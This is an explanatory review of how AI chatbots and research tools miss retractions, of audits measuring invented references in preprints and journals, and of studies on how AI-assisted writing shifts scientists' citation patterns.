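In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal describe asking ChatGPT for reliable evidence on how soy labels affect people's sense of taste. ChatGPT singled out a peer-reviewed 2002 paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as "the most directly relevant", but the *Journal of Sensory Studies* had retracted it in April 2017. Of the paper's 94 citations, 19 came after the retraction.

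The retraction notice could have been lost at several points between the journal and the chatbot's answer, the first being training. A model cannot learn in training about retractions made after its training text was collected. This retraction was nine years old, so that cannot be the reason here. But models can also miss retractions old enough to appear in their training text. All of Thelwall's 161 papers had lost their standing at least nine months before the models' training data ended, yet the models missed this for most of them. Thelwall does not know why, but suggests that the models may store the information in a way that a title and abstract seldom retrieve. Another plausible reason is that most writing about a paper appears before its retraction. By 2017 the soy paper had about 75 citations that treated it as an ordinary study.

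Some text written after a retraction does not mention it either. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* reports on a study of 1,181 such citations, which found that editors had added a fifth of them after the retraction with no warning to readers. Developers cannot easily correct a model after training. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives the example of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model that still answered confidently from a claim that had since been corrected in the scientific record.

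A tool that searches can find retractions missed in its training, provided it finds the notice. Journals commonly publish a retraction as a separate document that links to the paper. The soy paper's notice has its own identifier and contains little more than a statement that the paper overlaps with an earlier one. Copies of the paper downloaded before 2017 are not marked as retracted. Many papers also have copies on preprint servers and personal websites, where publishers cannot mark them.

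The database behind the tool may record retractions incompletely or not at all. Consensus told MIT Technology Review that its search engine had lacked good retraction data until recently, and Ai2 said that its tool did not automatically detect or remove retracted papers. The main registers also differ. Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, found 1,798 papers that Retraction Watch lists as retracted but that are not marked as retracted at Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly papers. It found another 20,458 that are marked at Crossref but missing from Retraction Watch.

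Finally, the model can leave out the retraction label when it writes its answer. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* describes tests in which the research tools Scite Assistant and Primo Research Assistant summarised a well-known retracted paper on scientific mentoring without a warning, although Scite's ordinary search marked the paper as retracted. ChatGPT and Gemini also failed to mention the retraction when they summarised an uploaded PDF with "RETRACTED" printed across its pages.

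Tay then repeated the test with a paper whose retraction had attracted only one Retraction Watch post and one comment elsewhere. Ai2's tool, which had warned about the mentoring paper, gave no warning this time. Tay thinks the earlier warning relied on other papers' discussion of the mentoring study, and the obscure paper had no such discussion. The deep research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini found both retractions because they search the open web, where the Retraction Watch post was. Searching the open web may also help explain why general chatbots did better than the research tools in Labenbacher and colleagues' audit. In a small field, where few people write about mistakes, a tool that relies on citing papers to detect retractions will miss most of them.

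McIntosh and Agrawal do not say whether ChatGPT searched the web before it recommended the soy paper, so it is unclear which of these failures occurred. A web search could have found the retraction, which Retraction Watch covered at the time in *First retraction appears for embattled food researcher Brian Wansink*.

### Withdrawn does not always mean wrong

The journal retracted the soy paper for "major overlap" with a paper that Wansink and three co-authors had published in 2000, not because its result was false (*Retraction Statement*, 2017). Repeating the claim is therefore less serious than it first looks, but it still distorts the evidence. A summary that cited both papers would count much the same material twice, making a thin literature look solid.

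The question asked for trustworthy research, but ChatGPT's answer also left out Wansink's record of retractions, which a knowledgeable colleague would have mentioned. By the end of 2018, journals had retracted at least 13 of his papers. Another of his soy papers, from 2003, was retracted partly because of "unreliable data" in a table, according to BuzzFeed News' *Food Scientist Brian Wansink Is Getting Yet Another Paper Retracted*.

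The Conversation's *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* defends some of Wansink's results. Three journals of the American Medical Association retracted six of his papers because Cornell University, his employer, could not provide an independent evaluation of them. Two of the six reported that people eat more from larger bowls, and other teams have replicated that effect. The article is not a neutral defence, since its author helped write a meta-analysis of such studies that appeared in a journal issue Wansink co-edited. But its general point holds, since other studies can show whether a retracted result is true.

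In McIntosh and Agrawal's second and more dangerous example, ChatGPT was asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a protein on immune cells, regulates the immune response. It offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, although the journal had retracted that paper in 2024 for falsified data. Anyone who planned an experiment based on the paper would be relying on false results.

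The audits score all these cases alike. Labenbacher and colleagues' reference list includes the Marseille hydroxychloroquine study and Wakefield's paper, but also a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, which its journal retracted because of the researchers' errors and replaced with a corrected version. Summarising the original trial without a warning would mislead readers much less than doing the same with Wakefield's paper. A useful warning would therefore give the reason for the retraction and point to any replacement, which few tools in these tests did.

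### Remedies

Most of the data that tools need is already free. The Retraction Watch database, with more than 60,000 retractions, is now part of Crossref, and any developer can download it, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). The best evidence that using such data helps comes from Consensus, which added retraction data from publishers, web crawling and Retraction Watch. When MIT Technology Review then repeated its test in August 2025, Consensus cited five of the 21 papers instead of 18. Elicit, which already removed papers that the open catalogue OpenAlex marks as retracted, had also cited five. This is a small before-and-after test on papers from one field, but a fall from 18 to 5 in two months is unlikely to be chance. Even so, Consensus still cited almost a quarter of the papers.

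Thornhill points out that the list also contains corrections, expressions of concern and reinstatements. A tool that treated every entry as a retraction would wrongly flag 2,471 works, including the 2020 paper that set out a widely used COVID-19 test. The journal corrected that paper but never retracted it.

Labels in a fixed place also help. In 2024 the US standards organisation NISO published a recommended practice that asks publishers to put the word "RETRACTED" at the start of a retracted paper's title and to pass the status on to databases. Two of the tests suggest that the title is a good place for the label. Three papers in Thelwall's collection of sound articles turned out to be retracted, with the label in their titles, and his models recognised it in eight of nine answers. The research tool Undermind caught the retraction of the obscure paper, which had the label in the title of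 its record, but missed the retraction of Tay's famous paper, which did not. However, Thelwall had asked his models about retraction, and without that prompt ChatGPT ignored even a retraction stamp across the page.

For this reason Tay recommends that ordinary software, not the language model, attach the warning. A program can look up the identifier of each cited paper just before the answer appears, and do the same for uploaded files. Labenbacher and colleagues also favour checks after the text is written, because developers cannot remove a retracted finding from a trained model. A lookup would catch a paper retracted the day before, but only if the registers list the retraction. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, does not call its database comprehensive, because people have to compile it by hand.

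Developers still have to choose between hiding retracted papers and marking them. Scopus AI leaves them out, which Labenbacher and colleagues think suits tools for evidence synthesis. They think a general chatbot should instead show the paper with its status, because people have good reasons to ask about retracted work. Hiding retracted papers makes scientific agreement harder, because someone who already believes a withdrawn finding and asks a tool about it learns nothing from the paper's absence, whereas a visible notice could change their mind.

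Neither approach deals with the papers that relied on the retracted one. If a tool drops a falsified trial but cites a meta-analysis that included it, the reader still gets the trial's result, averaged with others and harder to recognise. IRIT's *‘Feet of Clay’ Detector*, a public website, does list papers that cite retracted work. A publisher has also used the Retraction Watch data to look for systematic reviews that depend on retracted studies, and Retraction Watch reports that the publisher found scores of retracted papers in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous methods. Someone then has to redo each analysis without the retracted study to learn whether its conclusion still holds, which is harder than finding the affected reviews.

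## Invented references and AI-written reviews in the published record

A reader can look up a retracted paper and find the retraction notice, but language models also produce references to works that don't exist. Tests of how often they do this don't account for authors, who may notice a false reference and delete it, so several teams have examined posted and published papers.

### Counting references that match nothing

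*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv, the social science archive SSRN, and a random tenth of PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers.

*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes the matching rules. Software searched for each reference's title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, accepting small spelling differences and titles missing their beginning or end. This step matched 95.1% of references. A language model then removed news articles and other non-academic sources from the remainder and corrected titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked those up in Google Scholar.

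A reference that still matches nothing may be real, for example if it comes from a journal that the databases cover poorly. The rate of unmatched references was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated the November 2022 rate as the normal level of error and attributed only the excess to language models.

Suppose 1.0% of references matched nothing in November 2022, and 1.4% matched nothing in a later month with 900,000 references. At the November 2022 rate, about 9,000 of the later month's references would have matched nothing, but 12,600 did, so an estimated 3,600 were invented. The method cannot identify which ones. The actual calculation also adjusts for the journals that authors cited, because a shift towards poorly indexed journals would otherwise look like a rise in invented references.

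The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data. Its final two columns show how much the share of papers with unmatched references rose over the whole period, in percentage points.

| Archive | Excess unmatched references | Estimated number in the month | Rise in papers with up to 10% unmatched | Rise in papers with 50% or more unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
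| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 | 0.02 |

The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932 invented references, with the last four months projected by extending the growth curve. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The team must have scaled up that count from its sample, since 0.27% of the sampled references would be fewer than a thousand a month.

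Most of the growth was in papers with only a few unmatched references. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the problem does not come from a small number of wholly fake papers. Authors seem to take a mix of real and invented references from a model and miss some of the invented ones.

The evidence linking unmatched references to AI is correlational. Fields whose abstracts looked more AI-written had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The rise in unmatched references was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began taking references from AI on a large scale only once the tools could search the web and compile citations.

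### Why other audits find fewer

In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues (2026) reported on 2.5 million papers, also from PubMed Central. According to Tay, they tried to verify 97.1 million references with PubMed identifiers and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that for August 2025 alone.

The two methods probably err in opposite directions. An invented paper normally has no PubMed identifier, so checking only references that have identifiers would miss most inventions. The excess that Zhao and colleagues measured could include real papers whose titles a model garbled beyond recognition, or recent papers that the databases had not yet indexed. They regard their figure as a lower bound, however, because their matching rules were lenient.

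Topaz and colleagues also found that the share of papers containing an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

For *GHOSTCITE*, Xu and colleagues looked for invented references among 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers at eight leading conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their program searched bibliographic databases and then the web, and flagged a reference if it found no title at least 90% similar. Sixteen people spent about a month checking the 2,530 flagged references by hand and confirmed 739, in 604 papers, so about seven flags in ten were false alarms.

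The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and reached 1.61% in 2025. If the earlier average were the ordinary level of human error, AI would account for a little under half of the affected papers in 2025. AI's share may be larger, because the earlier average includes two years of chatbot use.

Over the six years, about one reference in 3,000 in the conference papers was invalid. Zhao and colleagues estimate about one in 260 for arXiv in August 2025. Some of that gap reflects real differences between the two sets of papers, since leading conferences are selective and arXiv reviews submissions only lightly, and the conference figure includes years before chatbots. The number of invented references in the literature is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more, although all three audits found that it has grown.

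### Who cites them and who gets the credit

In Zhao and colleagues' data, single authors and small teams cited works that do not exist at the highest rates. Before 2023, authors who cited such works had 62% fewer papers on arXiv and 73% fewer on SSRN than those who wrote comparable papers. By 2025 they had largely caught up in number of papers, so the people most likely to introduce false references now write many more papers than they used to.

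Invented references often use the names of real scientists. When a name matched an existing author in the right field, that author had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors cited in real references from the same month and field. The names were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to be male. Other invented references use invented names, so no real scientist gets credit from them.

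In papers with invented references, the real references matter more for citation concentration because there are far more of them. They too favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with the references in papers of the same month, subfield and reference-list length. This fits tests in which models favoured well-known work. But the comparison did not match authors by experience. The papers with invented references came disproportionately from newcomers, who may cite famous researchers more than specialists do even without AI.

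### From preprint to journal

arXiv's moderators do not audit reference lists, but they turn away papers for other faults. Among 30,981 submissions they rejected, 2.2% of references appeared to be invented by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references in submissions get through.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 85% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints remained when journals published the papers. Of 9,245 preprints with at least one unmatched reference, 3,992 had appeared elsewhere by December 2025, and they could compare 2,241 of these with the published version.

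This comparison covers only accepted papers. Fewer than half of the affected preprints had been published, and journals may have rejected some of the others, perhaps because of problems with their references. The 85% therefore measures how rarely editors and reviewers correct the references in accepted papers, and it overstates the share of invented references in preprints that end up in journals. The top tenth of biomedical journals had much lower rates and the bottom tenth had higher ones, but among the rest a journal's standing made no consistent difference.

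Invented references can appear even when an author has done the reading. In July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to format as references, according to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng. They did not check the result, and most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The authors presumably had real papers in mind, since they had the identifiers, but readers could not tell which papers those were.

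### More reviews and more formulaic papers

AI can also add whole papers that summarise or re-analyse earlier research. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, studied almost 17 million papers published from 2000 to 2024. Systematic reviews increased 40-fold, meta-analyses 29-fold and ordinary (narrative) reviews 4.4-fold, while papers that were not reviews increased 2.6-fold.

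Most of this growth came before ChatGPT. Smyth and Cunningham link it to earlier software that helps teams screen and manage papers, and to the citations that reviews attract. They found that this citation advantage has shrunk. The median meta-analysis from 2000–2009 received 1.40 times the average number of citations for its field and year, compared with 0.81 times for 2015–2024. The median systematic review fell from 1.04 to 0.86 times the average. Many of the new reviews repeat old ones. In 2016 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis complained that researchers had repeated some meta-analyses more than 20 times. Such repeats can lead readers to count the same studies more than once.

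The evidence that AI now writes many reviews is weaker. Smyth and Cunningham counted words that models overuse, such as "delve" and "intricacies", in the abstracts of 2024 papers, and subtracted the field's average for 2020. Among the quarter of papers with the highest scores in each field, narrative reviews had a median of 1.07 extra words per hundred, other papers 0.97, systematic reviews 0.93 and meta-analyses 0.68. These differences are small, and AI may not explain all of them. The 2020 baseline was the same for all papers in a field, so if narrative reviews already used more of these words before ChatGPT, part of their lead does not come from AI. A word count also can't show whether AI did more than polish the prose.

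The number of formulaic papers built from public datasets has risen sharply. Suchak and colleagues (*PLOS Biology*, 2025) searched for papers that use NHANES, a large US health survey, to link a single factor, such as a blood measurement, to a single disease. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to early October. The survey is free to download and covers hundreds of variables, so anyone with a template and a chatbot can produce such a paper quickly.

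Testing many pairs of variables produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 pairs with no real connection would yield about 50 "significant" results, and authors are likely to write up those 50 and not the other 950. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the associations remained significant.

Formulaic papers are probably more dangerous to scientific agreement than invented references. A reviewer who tries to pool an invented study finds no data and has to drop it. A formulaic paper has real data and references, so it can pass every check of its bibliography and enter a meta-analysis.

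### Limits set by archives and journals

arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model wrote, as Tay reports. Invented references count as such evidence, and so do a chatbot's comments left in the text and placeholder data that nobody replaced. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept the author's papers before arXiv will take them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the details on X and confirmed them in an interview with *Nature*. The rule does not forbid AI. It holds authors responsible for everything they submit.

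arXiv's computer science section had already restricted reviews. Since October 2025 it has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them, because moderators were receiving hundreds a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of papers. This may slow the flow of weak summaries, but it also delays good ones in a field where a review can be out of date within months.

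Some publishers, including PLOS and Frontiers, have tightened their requirements for papers based on public health datasets. Others, including the *Science* journals, use automated tools to check references. A *Science* spokesperson said the journals had not found an invented reference in any paper they had published, according to ifeng. Of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 70% strongly supported automatic checks. These checks take little work to run, but seven in ten flags in Xu and colleagues' audit were false alarms, so somebody still has to look at each flag before accusing an author.

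### False items that spread

An invented reference does more damage if later authors copy it. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* discusses one that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. The named authors had written on related subjects, but the work did not exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works it knows only from other papers' reference lists, so a mistaken reference can get its own entry, which an author who looks it up will find. Tay cautions that this one may not have started with AI, since such errors are older than chatbots.

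The large audit would miss this example. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar listed it with at least three citations, because many obscure but real works appear there only as citations. The audit therefore stops counting an invented reference once enough papers have copied it. Zhao and colleagues did find that a growing share of references with no identifiable publication already had Google Scholar entries from other papers.

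In a 2025 article in The Conversation, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri traced how the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which describes no real technique, passed from papers into AI models. Software that digitised two papers from the 1950s had joined "vegetative" in one column of text to "electron microscopy" in the next. Decades later the phrase appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used it.

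The three researchers then gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly produced the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not, which suggests that it entered through the larger body of web text used to train GPT-3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. An author who relies on such a model can therefore put the phrase into a new paper, and later models may learn it from that paper.

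Neither error changed a field's consensus. Specialists recognise "vegetative electron microscopy" as a mistake. A plausible false claim would spread the same way but be harder to notice, especially in a review that other authors use instead of the original studies. Invented references in biomedicine often appear in review articles that shape clinical guidelines, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

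Most papers with invented references have only a few among dozens of real ones, and a claim with ten sources loses little if one of them does not exist. The harm is greatest when the invented reference is a claim's only support. Zhao and colleagues think papers more commonly cite a real source for something the source does not show. In tests of research agents, sources often failed to support the sentences citing them, which is consistent with this view. No audit of comparable size has measured this error in published papers, because checking for it requires reading the sources.

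### Whether newer tools are ending the problem

In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that the effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their results as showing that the best models' rate of invented citations is at or close to zero.

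Tools that search before they write have an additional safeguard. Tay explains that a typical system labels each paper it retrieves and requires the model to cite by label. Ordinary software then checks the labels in the draft against the retrieved list, sends the draft back if any label does not match, and adds the full references. The model has no opportunity to invent a reference because it never writes one out.

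Tay also checked 100 references, half from Consensus and half from Undermind. All were real, although some had the wrong year or a title from another version of the paper. The sample is too small to prove much by itself, since a tool that invented one reference in 250, about the excess rate on arXiv, would pass such a test two times in three. The design of these systems is a better reason to expect few invented references.

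The published record will take longer to improve. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the comparison appeared online. Papers on other subjects written with a chatbot face similar delays, so those appearing in late 2026 may still contain references that a 2025 model invented. The rate of invented references was still rising when Zhao and colleagues' data ended in August 2025 and when Topaz and colleagues' ended in early 2026. If newer models have solved the problem, the rate should fall first in preprints, which appear soon after they are written.

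Invented references already in print will remain there unless journals correct them. Better models do not remove them from reference lists or from the databases that copy those lists. A tool that checks only whether a work has a database record would accept an invented work that has acquired one.

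## What scientists cite after they adopt AI

If AI changes what scientists cite, most of the change will involve real papers, so an audit for nonexistent references would miss it. Researchers look for such changes by comparing the reference lists of authors who use AI with those of similar authors who do not, or with the same authors' earlier lists. Unlike tests of the tools alone, these comparisons also capture what people do with a tool's suggestions.

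Models favour well-known papers in laboratory tests, but Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues found that authors who began writing with AI went on to cite newer papers, more books and no more highly cited work than before (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, December 2025). Several later studies dispute or build on this comparison.

### Detecting AI use from abstracts

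Kusumegi and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. To build a detector, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared the two versions to find which words the model used more often than people did. The detector estimated how much of each later abstract resembled the model's writing. If that share passed a threshold, such as 10%, the researchers counted the paper as AI-assisted. They used the date of an author's first such paper as the date of adoption.

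The detector looks only for signs of AI in a paper's wording, so it counts someone who finds every reference by hand and has ChatGPT polish the abstract as an adopter, but not someone who relies on a literature tool and writes without help. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, shows how little AI use in writing can overlap with other uses. Among economics working papers, only about one in seven that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose according to a different detector, and only about one in eight of those with AI-like prose disclosed any use. Some authors surely didn't disclose their use, but four in five disclosures also mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or search, which need not change a paper's wording.

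### Readers arriving from Bing

One part of the *Science* study does not depend on the detector. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads, each with a user identifier and the referring site. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which used GPT-4 and was the first widely adopted AI search tool. If it changed what people read, the papers people reached from Bing should have changed more than those they reached from Google.

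For example, suppose books made up 10 of every 1,000 visits from each search engine before the release. Afterwards they made up 13 of every 1,000 from Bing and 10.3 from Google. Bing's rate rose by 30% and Google's by 3%, so the estimated effect is 1.30 / 1.03, a rise of 26%. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any change that affected both groups of visitors equally.

The estimate was 26.3%. Bing users also began opening papers that were about two months newer (0.18 years) and had fewer citations. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can find material buried in long documents, which would explain the result for books.

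This is the closest the field studies come to testing AI search itself, but a visit from Bing may have come from its ordinary results rather than the chat. People may also have begun exploring new subjects on Bing while using Google to look up papers they already knew. Visits from Bing would then become more varied even if people's reading as a whole did not. Most people who open a paper never cite it.

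### References after adoption

Kusumegi and colleagues linked the preprints to 101.6 million references. They compared each adopter's references, before and after the first flagged paper, with those of authors the detector never flagged.

| Archive | Citations to books | Age of references | Citation counts of references |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.9% more | 0.379 years younger | 2.34% lower |
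| arXiv | 14.1% more | 0.436 years younger | 4.29% lower |
| bioRxiv | 7.8% more | 0.222 years younger | 0.80% lower |
| SSRN | 2.5% more (could be chance) | 0.422 years younger | 0.92% lower (could be chance) |

These are small shifts. The overall change in age is about four and a half months.

Adopters' references probably have fewer citations because they are younger. If a typical cited paper is ten years old and has gained citations at a steady rate, one that is 0.379 years younger has about 4% fewer. Adopters' references had only 2.34% fewer, so adopters seem to have cited work that was about as popular for its age as before. The result is good evidence against a turn to famous papers, but weak evidence that AI led adopters to neglected ones.

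Kusumegi and colleagues describe a shift to a "more diverse knowledge base". Newer references do not show greater diversity, because a whole field can move to the same new papers. In the 2008 dispute over online journals, for example, James Evans reported that citations had become both more recent and more concentrated.

### The dispute over adoption dates

The *Science* study also reported that authors posted more preprints after adopting AI: 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that dating adoption by the first flagged paper would produce a rise even if AI had no effect.

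If the detector flagged 15% of papers at random, an author who posted one paper in a month would have a 15% chance of a flag, and an author who posted four would have a 48% chance. Adoption would therefore tend to be dated to months when an author posted more papers. The month before adoption cannot contain a flagged paper, so it would tend to have fewer papers than average. In the simplest version of their model, an author whose average output never changed would appear to post 18% more papers after adoption (1 / 0.85 = 1.18).

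Renault and colleagues simulated authors whose output did not respond to AI. When they dated each author's adoption of AI by the first flagged paper, they found a statistically significant rise in output in 99.8% of tests, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They also repeated the original analysis on real preprints, but flagged any abstract that contained an everyday word such as "data", "paper" or "find". The apparent rise was as large as with the AI detector.

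In August 2026, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the problem is real but too small to explain their result. They compared the detector with a random flag that fired equally often, and the detector still showed about 13% more output. They also tried four designs that avoid the problem. In one, authors flagged in 2023 posted 17% more papers a month in early 2024 than in early 2022, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. That design has no comparison group, so anything else that raised output between 2022 and 2024 could have contributed. A design meant to give a lower bound found about 7% more output. The association remains, but these estimates are well below the original 36% to 60%, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused the increase.

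Neither side tested the citation results. The reply notes that the comment concerns only output, and the Bing comparison is unaffected because it does not use adoption dates. The analysis of references does use them. It measures an average per paper, so busy months do not distort it directly, but the adoption dates could distort it in another way.

Dating adoption from an author's first paper after ChatGPT's release with an AI-like abstract can make their references seem to get younger even if their habits have not changed. Suppose one in five of an author's papers is on a fashionable topic, has an abstract that resembles AI text, and cites work two years younger than the author's other papers do. None of the papers between the release and the adoption date can be of this kind, but a fifth of the later ones are, so the average reference becomes 0.4 years younger. The real distortion is probably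 much smaller, because the detector responds to wording and not to topic, but nobody has measured it.

The same doubt applies to *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025), which reuses the adoption dates. (Evans is the sociologist from the 2008 dispute.) After adoption, authors more often cited a paper without citing any of its references or any paper that cites it. The increase was small, 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations depending on the archive.

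Fang and Evans interpret isolated citations as a sign that ideas are travelling between fields, since an author can borrow a method without the literature around it. The same pattern would appear if authors cited a paper from a chatbot's answer without looking at the debate around it. Isolated citations are often passing mentions. In a separate sample of 3.2 million papers, authors mentioned such a source 1.31 times in the text on average, compared with 1.59 to 1.82 times for other sources.

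### Authors who already cited differently

Authors choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have cited differently before they started. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 authors who published a first-authored paper every year from 2023 to September 2026. They predicted how many of each author's abstracts would look AI-assisted, given the author's field, country, career stage and other details. They compared authors who stayed below the prediction in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026 with authors who met or exceeded it in both periods.

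Before 2023, authors who would later show few signs of AI use cited work that was 10.50 years old on average, compared with 9.75 years for those who would later show more. That nine-month gap is twice the effect Kusumegi and colleagues estimated. By 2025–2026 it had grown to 19 months, almost entirely because the authors with more signs of AI use had started citing more recent work.

The *Science* study compares authors with their own past, so a gap that existed beforehand does not by itself undermine it. But authors who already preferred recent work may have been moving further in that direction without AI, so the widening gap could reflect an AI effect or a continuing difference in habits.

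Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in how often authors returned to sources they had cited before. Authors with fewer signs of AI use did so more, by 3 percentage points before 2023 and by 8 in 2025–2026. These authors also drew on fewer subfields. If AI contributed to the widening gap, it made authors rely less on papers they already knew. This could help them notice evidence against their views, or it could lead them to cite papers they know less well.

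A paper's topic also affects what it cites. Fourie compared each economist's papers and found that those disclosing AI use cited more recent work but did not have longer reference lists. The gap in recency shrank by more than half after excluding papers about AI, which have to cite recent work because their subject is new. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI fields, but their sample may still include papers about AI, since economists and doctors write about it too.

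In health informatics, *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a set of 69,209 papers, the AI-assisted ones cited more references, from a wider range of topics, than other recent papers, although their own subjects were narrower. The study compares different authors, and the AI-assisted papers came more often from countries where English is not the main language, so the longer lists may reflect who uses AI rather than an effect of AI. Feng and colleagues also warn that some of the extra references may have little to do with the argument.

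Part of the link between AI-like writing and broad citing may not be caused by chatbots. In *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, Yan and Ni (2026) analysed about two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024, comparing each author's papers across years. Papers with more AI-like wording already cited a wider range of fields in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By 2024 the link was only about a third as strong. AI-like papers still cited slightly more fields than others, but Yan and Ni suspect that AI now mainly helps authors combine literature close to their own specialty.

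### AI as a research method

Much of the evidence that AI narrows science concerns the use of AI in research rather than for literature synthesis. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in 2026. The researchers applied a language model to titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI in the research, and its classifications agreed well with experts'. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

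Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The AI batches covered 4.63% less, and the gap appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

They also measured engagement, which is how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. They sampled 590 million pairs of papers with a common source, and in about 9% of them one paper cited the other. Ten papers with a common source make 45 pairs, so about four would be linked this way. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which would leave about three. Citations to AI papers were also more unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 versus 0.690 for other papers.

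Low engagement matters for consensus because papers can look like agreement even when their authors have not read each other's work. Hao and colleagues found that some pairs of papers were extremely similar but did not cite each other, a sign of duplicated work.

But these findings are weak evidence about the effects of AI literature synthesis. The most common methods in the AI papers included support vector machines, principal component analysis and neural networks for images, which researchers use to analyse data. Papers whose writers had ChatGPT summarise the literature usually do not count as AI papers, because abstracts seldom mention it. Hao and colleagues think that AI papers cluster because the methods need plenty of data and so draw researchers to topics that have it. That explanation would not apply to literature tools, which do not need such data. Papers that share any one method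 would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than papers in general. The early results for the period since 2023 are in the same direction as the older ones, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, separated papers that use AI as a method from those that only mention it, in a collection of 227 million works up to 2024. In most fields, the share of works on the five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among those that used AI. Almost three-quarters of the works that used AI cited at least one computer science paper, compared with under 30% of other works, but they were no more likely to cite other outside fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues put literature search with a chatbot in a separate category and expect it to have little effect on what science can discover, though they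 could not test this with their data.

### Few breaks in the trend

If AI were already changing science as a whole, long-running trends should have changed direction after 2022. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They found few, apart from shifts in the use of about a thousand words.

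To measure topic diversity, Bekkerman and colleagues drew random pairs of papers from each year and calculated how little the scientific terms in each pair overlapped. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. It fell in computer science, but the fall began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. Most of an apparent sharp drop in the health and life sciences after 2022 disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles, which more and more journals print in a standard form.

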